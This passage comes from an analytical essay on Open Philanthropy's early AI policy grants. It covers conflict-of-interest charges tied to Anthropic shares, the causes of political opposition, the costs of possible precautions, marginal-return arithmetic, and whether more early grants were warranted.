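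Later reporting revealed less than its headlines suggested. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET to the White House, where Buchanan helped design the chip controls that Anthropic later defended. But the same documents show that the government reimbursed Georgetown monthly for Buchanan's salary, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his White House work. The article also acknowledges that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

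The conflict of interest has grown since then. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a personal interest. That made the charity's future grants depend on the company's success. The critic Bass (2026) claims the shares rose to more than $7.7 billion within about 16 months, though this is unconfirmed. If the figure is right, a rule that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would cost the charity about $770 million, more than five times the total of the fifteen early grants listed at the start. Bass thinks the shares give grantees a reason to exaggerate AI's dangers. The conflict is real, but the shares could equally give grantees a reason to oppose strict rules, so it is unclear which way it would influence them.

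Critics who say the funding narrowed the debate are right about the funder's preferences but have not shown that it had this effect. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they often found regulation of smaller harms too restrictive, so Raji had good reason to think they did not share her priorities. More than half a dozen researchers told Politico for a later article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that staff paid with this money were skewing policymakers' discussions. But according to Berger, the Senate's 2023 AI forums led to no meaningful legislation in 2024, so it is hard to find a privacy or discrimination law that was displaced by one about extinction. An evaluator could look for an effect by comparing the bills and hearing questions of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that did not.

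Partisanship is the weakest charge against the grants, though it has more merit against the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, who gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Two of the four senators whose fellows Bordelon discussed were Republicans, and in September 2026 members of both parties urged House leaders to act against AI catastrophes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Republicans did have one reason to be suspicious of CSET, since its best-known alumni in government had all served in Biden's administration.

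### Did the grants cause the opposition?

At least some of the official criticism came directly from reporting on the grants, since Cruz cited Bordelon. But the people who paid for the organised opposition had much larger interests to protect. Companies spent more than $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The fund aimed to discourage AI regulation, and investors on that scale would have wanted to do so even if no one had paid for fellows in Congress.

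Cruz also attacked the Future of Privacy Forum, which had no connection to the early grants discussed here. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he demanded answers about the group's federal grants because it had supported state AI laws he disliked. The grants gave him a way to pursue his objection to the regulation.

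Several signs could help to separate the two causes.

| Sign | Expected if the grants were the main cause | Expected if the money at stake in AI was | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opposition peaks after reports about the donors | Opposition follows bills and rising investment | Both, but the organised lobby emerged in 2024, as bills advanced |
| Targets | Critics spare groups with other funders | Critics attack any group that wants regulation | Cruz attacked both kinds |
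| Other subjects | Biosecurity fellows meet as much hostility as AI fellows | AI fellows meet much more | Most attacks concern AI |
| Changes by the donor | Attacks fade after he gives up his shares | Attacks continue | They grew after 2025 |

The last sign is weak, because a bad reputation can outlast its cause and the shares went to Moskovitz's own charity. The newest attacks also have a more recent cause. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political funds on the side of AI safety and anti-industry populism spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterm elections, while those on the technology industry's side spent $27.9 million. Anyone who paid for an opposing campaign that autumn was responding to that spending at least as much as to a think tank founded in 2019.

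Most of the opposition would probably have arisen without the early grants, which mainly influenced whom the opponents attacked and what they said. A researcher could test this by comparing politicians who received money from AI investors with party colleagues who did not. If both groups attacked the funding network equally often, the investors' money would look less important.

### Precautions and their price

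Open Philanthropy could have taken several precautions when it made the grants, and each had a cost.

| Precaution | Charge it would weaken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require money from several unconnected funders | One donor controls the field | A later or smaller start, because few others would pay |
| Name the original donor behind every fellow | Secrecy | Some offices refuse fellows, and opponents get a ready-made map |
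| Balance placements between the parties | Partisanship | Some fellows go where they are less useful |
| Guarantee the grantee's independence in writing | The donor dictates the advice | The funder can't stop advice it thinks harmful |
| Hold no shares or board seats in AI companies | Conflict of interest | Lost influence and investment returns |

Disclosure was the easiest option. A line on each fellow's profile naming the donor, the amount and the donor's investments would have taken almost no effort and left a reporter with much less to reveal. Some offices might have turned fellows away as a result, but those offices would have been the most embarrassed to learn about the donor from Politico.

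Guarantees of independence achieved less than a funder might hope, because a donor can have influence without giving orders if it funds people who already agree with it. CSET told Bordelon that it had complete discretion over its research, and RAND pointed to rules against donors' influence, yet both remained part of the story.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a much stricter rule, telling Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. This would have barred Horizon's AI fellows from working on AI. A narrower rule could have barred them only from working on bills that directly affected a company in which the donor held shares. Even this would have kept Blumenthal's fellow from working on licences, where someone who had worked at OpenAI might have been most useful.

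By late 2023, Horizon had found other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Insisting on other donors in 2021 might have delayed the first class until after ChatGPT's release, when trained people were already in demand.

Avoiding AI shares would have been the most effective protection against the conflict-of-interest charge, but also by far the most expensive. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, before Open Philanthropy renewed CSET's funding that August and before the first fellows started work. If Bass's figure is right, not investing would have cost Moskovitz's charity more than $7 billion, about fifty times the total of the fifteen early grants. A donor could reasonably accept years of hostile articles in exchange for that much money for good causes, but the grantees, who face much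 of the hostility, had no say in the investment.

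## Should more such grants have been made?

The fifteen early grants listed at the start cost about $141 million over little more than five years. In 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money on AI, one of its grantmakers wrote that May in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If the subject deserves that much now, funders may have spent too little when hardly anyone else was paying. The argument that they should have made more early bets depends on five claims:

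1. The early grants did enough good per dollar to clear the funding bar.
2. Other projects existed, or somebody could have started them, that would have cleared it too.
3. Funders left those projects unfunded out of caution, and not because they lacked people to run them or staff to investigate them.
4. The next grants would have done nearly as much good as the ones that funders made.
5. Funders could have known all this at the time.

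If the five claims were independent and each 80% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be only 33%. But the claims are related, and one that is partly true can still justify a smaller increase.

### Did the early grants clear the bar?

Berger wrote in 2024 that without Open Philanthropy's early work, fewer people with experience of AI would have been ready to help, and policymakers would have acted more slowly. That is plausible, and it fits what happened in Britain. But he didn't estimate the benefit per dollar, and acting sooner helps only if the action is good. The American government acted fast on chips, and people still disagree about whether it should have.

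Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, lists CSET among the funder's successes for its public data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance. It doesn't mention CSET's part in the export controls. Such data is unlikely to do harm, but it would have to be very useful to justify more than $100 million by itself.

Better evidence may exist inside the organisation. According to Berger, its staff forecast the main outcomes of the grants they approve and track the results. If they did this for the early policy grants, the forecasts would be stronger evidence than any judgement written after ChatGPT's release, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit what happened. Until somebody publishes them, the first claim is most convincing for cheap grants such as CLTR's, which needed only a small effect to justify their cost.

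### What the next dollar would have bought

Even if the early grants were excellent, further grants might not have been. If a funder picks the best projects first, the marginal return (the benefit of the next dollar) is lower than the average return on the money already spent.

Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns where it has no clear data. As Berger explains, this means that if the money available to a field falls by 1%, the next grant becomes about 1% more cost-effective. If the money halves, the next grant becomes twice as cost-effective. The benefit of the next dollar is therefore proportional to 1/*S*, where *S* is total spending.

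Suppose that the next dollar returns three times the bar when spending is $100 million. At *S* million dollars it returns 300/*S* times the bar, so spending could rise to $300 million before the next dollar only met the bar. The area under that curve from $100 million to $300 million is 300 × ln(300/100), or about 330, so the extra $200 million would do as much good as about $330 million spent at the bar, a gain of about $130 million.

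On the same curve, the average return on past spending can greatly overstate the return on further spending. The money spent between $10 million and $100 million returned 7.7 times the bar on average (300 × ln 10 ÷ 90). An evaluator who expected the next $200 million to match that average would predict $1.5 billion worth of benefit, nearly five times the true figure.

These calculations leave out the possibility of harm. If each further grant had a 10% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, the expected return would fall by a fifth, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

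| Chance that a further grant does harm | Total spending at which the next dollar only meets the bar | Gain from raising spending to that level |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $130 million |
| 10% | $240 million | $70 million |
| 20% | $180 million | $26 million |
| 33% | $100 million | None |

A funder that overlooked a 20% chance of harm and spent the whole $200 million would get about $198 million worth of benefit, slightly less than if it had spent the money on grants that just met the funding bar. If a harmful grant did three times as much damage as a good grant did good, a 10% chance of harm would give the same result. A political backlash would reduce the benefit further.

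The logarithmic rule may also fit AI policy badly. It assumes that funders make the best grants first, but a think tank like CSET only becomes possible when someone suitable is willing to lead it. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that many of the funder's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning so far above the funding bar that they would still have cleared it with a somewhat smaller budget. Before making them, staff had to recruit a founder or in effect create the grantee organisation themselves. A larger budget would not have produced more such grants unless somebody had also done that work.

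Berger had argued in 2024 that opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks varied much more in quality than those in global health, where many projects are close to the funding bar. Lowering the bar a little for catastrophic risk work would therefore add relatively few grants.

### Were there other projects to fund?

Open Philanthropy's list of its early AI governance grants has two from 2019, CSET's and a renewal for 80,000 Hours, and 17 from 2020. Good projects are unlikely to have become eight times as common in a year, so Open Philanthropy probably missed some in 2019.

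The funder can't have missed as many projects as the number today might imply. Berger estimated in 2024 that the number of projects above the funding bar, across all catastrophic risks, had been growing by about 50% a year. At that rate the number more than triples in three years, so most of the projects available in 2022 could not have been funded in 2019. But some of the growth came from earlier grants, which had trained people who then started their own projects. This is a good reason to think that a little more money early on would have achieved a lot.

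One neglected subject was the uncertainty that made funders hesitate. The reader who told Muehlhauser in 2021 that hardly anyone had tried to identify good intermediate goals had spoken to people at GovAI, CSET and other institutes while considering a policy project. They repeatedly said that nobody was doing such research and that some other organisation should do it. The reader had found it fairly easy to think of goals that seemed safe, such as making it clear who is responsible when armed forces buy AI software.

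The unpublished attempts Muehlhauser mentioned in reply had persuaded few people. But outsiders can't check or improve work they haven't seen, so those failures are weak evidence about what an open, well-funded effort would have achieved. In the illustration above, research that cut the chance of harm from 20% to 10% would raise the gain from further spending by $44 million. Five researchers at $200,000 a year each would have cost $1 million a year, less than a tenth of what CSET was receiving.

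Policy groups on the political right may have been another gap. In late 2024 Muehlhauser, writing online as lukeprog, said that his team had been looking for such projects for years, with millions and perhaps tens of millions of dollars available, but had found only a few that were good enough. A critic answered that Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some of this work had discouraged people from starting such groups, and that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do it well. Both may be right. A funder that receives few good applications can't easily tell whether good projects are rare or their founders chose not to apply.

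### Caution, staff or founders

Caution certainly affected which grants Open Philanthropy made, but it is less clear that caution determined how many. In his 2020 account, Muehlhauser wrote that spending on AI governance varied greatly from year to year, depending on how much time staff had and which opportunities they happened to find.

The growth of the wider programme also suggests that staff were short of time. Between 2019 and 2022 Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold while the number of staff working on them only doubled, so each person was responsible for about three and a half times as much money. These figures include biosecurity and other subjects, but a funder held back mainly by caution would hardly have increased its grants so fast.

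The shortage of grantmakers has continued. According to the 2026 recruitment post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually wait another year. A sceptical reader named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The reader, who had been a temporary assessor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said that its assessors distribute millions after a month or two of work and asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same.

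The grantmaker replied that a good organisation might still need money because it wanted other donors, because the extra work would not meet the grantmaker's standard for funding, or because nobody had time to investigate it. The new staff would also spend much of their time working out what the field lacked and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than choosing among applications.

A funder with billions of dollars can't use a shortage of grantmakers as an excuse, because it can hire more. The post mentions four people who joined Coefficient Giving as recent graduates or around the time of graduate school and directed a lot of money within 18 months. However, Coefficient Giving needs experienced managers before it can hire many more people like them. Berger accepted in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. He also noted that there were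 few experienced people to recruit because so few other funders had worked in the field.

Founders are harder to find. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects. If the organisation still has to advertise for founders after a decade of paying to train people, good ones must have been very rare in 2019. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety research, described a similar shortage there. A lack of grantmakers had limited his team's spending, but when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

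What counts as excellent depends partly on who is judging. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders. The group had run out of money after Open Philanthropy and others declined to support it. None of the grantmakers seemed to have made grants outside effective altruism, and people with a research background outnumbered political advocates by about four to one. The group's head thought such staff would naturally prefer research to advocacy, and wanted them to score applications against published criteria, as many foundations do.

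The critic had an obvious grievance. Scoring groups by their meetings or media citations would also reward activity, which is a poor measure of influence. Still, the criticism is a reason to doubt that nothing else was worth funding in 2019, because grantmakers with other backgrounds might have found something. Coefficient Giving has since put Caleb Watney, who has long experience in national policymaking, in charge of its American AI policy grants. Watney is recruiting "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers.

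### What the funder has said about its own record

People who think Open Philanthropy was too cautious can quote its chief executive in support, but he was usually writing about subjects other than early policy grants.

| Date | Berger's verdict | What it covers | Relevance to early policy grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Hiring was too slow, with staff doubling while grants rose more than sevenfold | All catastrophic risks, 2019 to 2022 | Some, since AI policy was part of the total |
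| March 2025 | Spending was "too slow" | Technical AI safety research | None |
| March 2026 | "Early bets compound" | Training programmes and research centres for AI safety, along with housing and farm animals | Some, though no example is a policy institute |

Even Berger's 2024 verdict is mostly about later years. He complained that Open Philanthropy had too few staff to pursue the opportunities that appeared as AI became a prominent public issue, not that it had turned down good policy grants in 2019.

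The 2025 verdict concerns a mistake in funding technical research, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy should have spent more on think tanks. Berger explained that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior technical staff and had been disappointed by its earlier grants for technical research. It then took too long to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive. It has since increased its technical grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

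Berger's main AI example for the claim that early bets compound is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people to do AI safety research. It was a student side project when Open Philanthropy gave its forerunner $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. (Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined its staff.) The example shows that a large first grant isn't always necessary, but not how often small grants lead to this kind of growth, since he chose it because it succeeded.

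Berger was most critical of a delay in a field unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy identified lead poisoning in poorer countries as a possible cause to fund in 2019 and commissioned a report, published in 2021. It took another two and a half years to start serious work, and made only three grants in the area in the meantime. At first its staff thought GiveWell had the problem covered. Later they postponed hiring somebody until they knew their budget. Berger thought each decision seemed reasonable by itself, but together they caused a "painfully long delay". In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he counts failures to invest sooner in neglected areas among the organisation's largest regrets.

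This is a good argument for moving quickly once a funder has found a good project, but it is less helpful for deciding which projects are good. Nobody seriously doubted that children would be better off with less lead in their blood, so further research could only change the estimate of how much they would benefit. In AI policy, further research might have shown that a grant would do harm, so waiting had some value that it lacked in the case of lead.

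### Hindsight and selection

ChatGPT makes the early grants look better than they could have looked when they were made. Suppose a grant to a think tank is worth five times the bar if governments take a serious interest in AI within five years, and half the bar if they don't. A funder in 2019 who put the chance of that interest at 20% would have expected a return of 1.4 times the bar (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5). An evaluator in 2024, who knows that governments did take an interest, sees a return of five times the bar and wonders why the funder hesitated.

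Open Philanthropy foresaw part of what happened. Its 2016 forecast of transformative AI, which Berger and Oehlsen recall felt very bold at the time, was enough to justify preparing early. But Berger admitted that the public's interest after ChatGPT had surprised the organisation, even though the technology had not. Before 2023, funders could have known that officials might one day need advice on AI, but not that they would want it so soon or that the advice would be good.

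An evaluator who looked only at AI policy would overestimate how much early spending on expertise usually achieves. As with AI, Open Philanthropy had paid to build up the field of biosecurity before an unexpected event, COVID, made governments take notice. Berger credits the biosecurity work with some meaningful accomplishments, but he calls the global response to COVID "deeply suboptimal" and says that governments have largely failed to make the necessary reforms since.

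### The FTX Future Fund and Wytham Abbey

The FTX Future Fund is the closest thing to a trial of much faster giving. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed the fund. It quickly became a major supporter of work on catastrophic risks, including some organisations that Open Philanthropy also supported. It collapsed with the exchange in late 2022, when Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light. Grantees had made plans based on its promises, but some never received the money and others had to give it back.

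The fund also led Open Philanthropy to accept weaker projects. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, and under the logarithmic rule, doubling a field's expected funding halves the good expected from the next grant. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of the field's future funding by more than half. It raised its standard for grants and resolved to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of some giving in that period.

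The fund collapsed because of fraud rather than bad grants, so its collapse doesn't prove that giving quickly is a mistake. But the grants made while money seemed plentiful are better evidence than the successes of 2019 of what lower standards for funding would achieve.

The best known of these grants paid for Wytham Abbey, a manor house. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million in two grants to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity, to buy, renovate and run it as a conference venue. That was about five times the total CLTR is known to have received by the end of 2022. According to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), the charity bought the house in April 2022 and decided to sell after its backers stopped supporting its use as a venue. Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss* gives the sale price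 as £5.95 million. If the full sale price counts as money recovered, the venue's net cost was about £11 million.

Berger's defence of the grant also applies to policy grants. He argued that if a funder's expected resources fall by half and it regrets none of its earlier grants, it wasn't spending aggressively enough before. This is right in principle, so a few failures among the early grants would not show that Open Philanthropy had made too many. But the forecast that had made the grant he was defending look worthwhile was badly wrong.

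The price the charity had paid for Wytham Abbey was no reason to keep it. The charity only had to compare the good that future events there would do with what it could achieve with the sale money and the savings on running costs. Some supporters thought the sale was the real mistake. One reader of *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* argued that it was probably better to keep the venue running than to sell at a huge loss, and suspected that the motive was to protect reputations.

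### Which further grants would have been best

Open Philanthropy probably should have spent more on AI policy before 2023, though perhaps tens of millions of dollars more rather than hundreds of millions. It would have had to hire more grantmakers first.

The case is strongest for funding published research on intermediate goals. It was cheap, people in the field said that nobody was doing it, and it could have made every later grant safer. The main risk was that it would persuade nobody. A funder could have limited the loss by paying for two years and renewing the grant only if people who had disagreed with the researchers found the work useful.

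CLTR was a small policy group with modest aims. Its early proposals were cheap and fairly safe, so Open Philanthropy had less reason to wait until 2024 to support it than it would have had with a group that wanted to restrict trade or regulate companies. Grants to a few similar groups in other capitals might have been good value, if Open Philanthropy could have found founders with as much experience of government as Mercer and Dannreuther.

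The evidence for more training programmes is encouraging but biased. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes the funder's 2023 survey of people working in the field or likely to enter it. In that survey, 60% named a programme or organisation the funder was supporting among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were the most common, named by 25%. But the survey missed people who attended the same programmes and then did something else, so more fellowships would have been less certain to succeed than the survey suggests.

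With the $55 million it gave to found CSET, Open Philanthropy could have made 220 grants the size of the one that started MATS. If one in fifty had grown as MATS did, there would have been four or five such organisations. But 220 projects would have needed investigating, and Open Philanthropy's staff were already short of time. Open Philanthropy could have given some of the money to other people to distribute, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, but it would then have had less control over harmful grants.

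A second large think tank on AI and national security looks much less attractive. It would have competed with CSET for the same officials and few experienced leaders, and it might have added to the pressure for policies whose value was unknown. Campaigns for particular AI laws would have been even riskier, because even specialists disagreed at the time about whether regulation would help.

The evidence least supports another grant like Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI, which paid for a board seat at a laboratory building AI. The same money would have paid for six teams of five researchers to study intermediate goals for five years.
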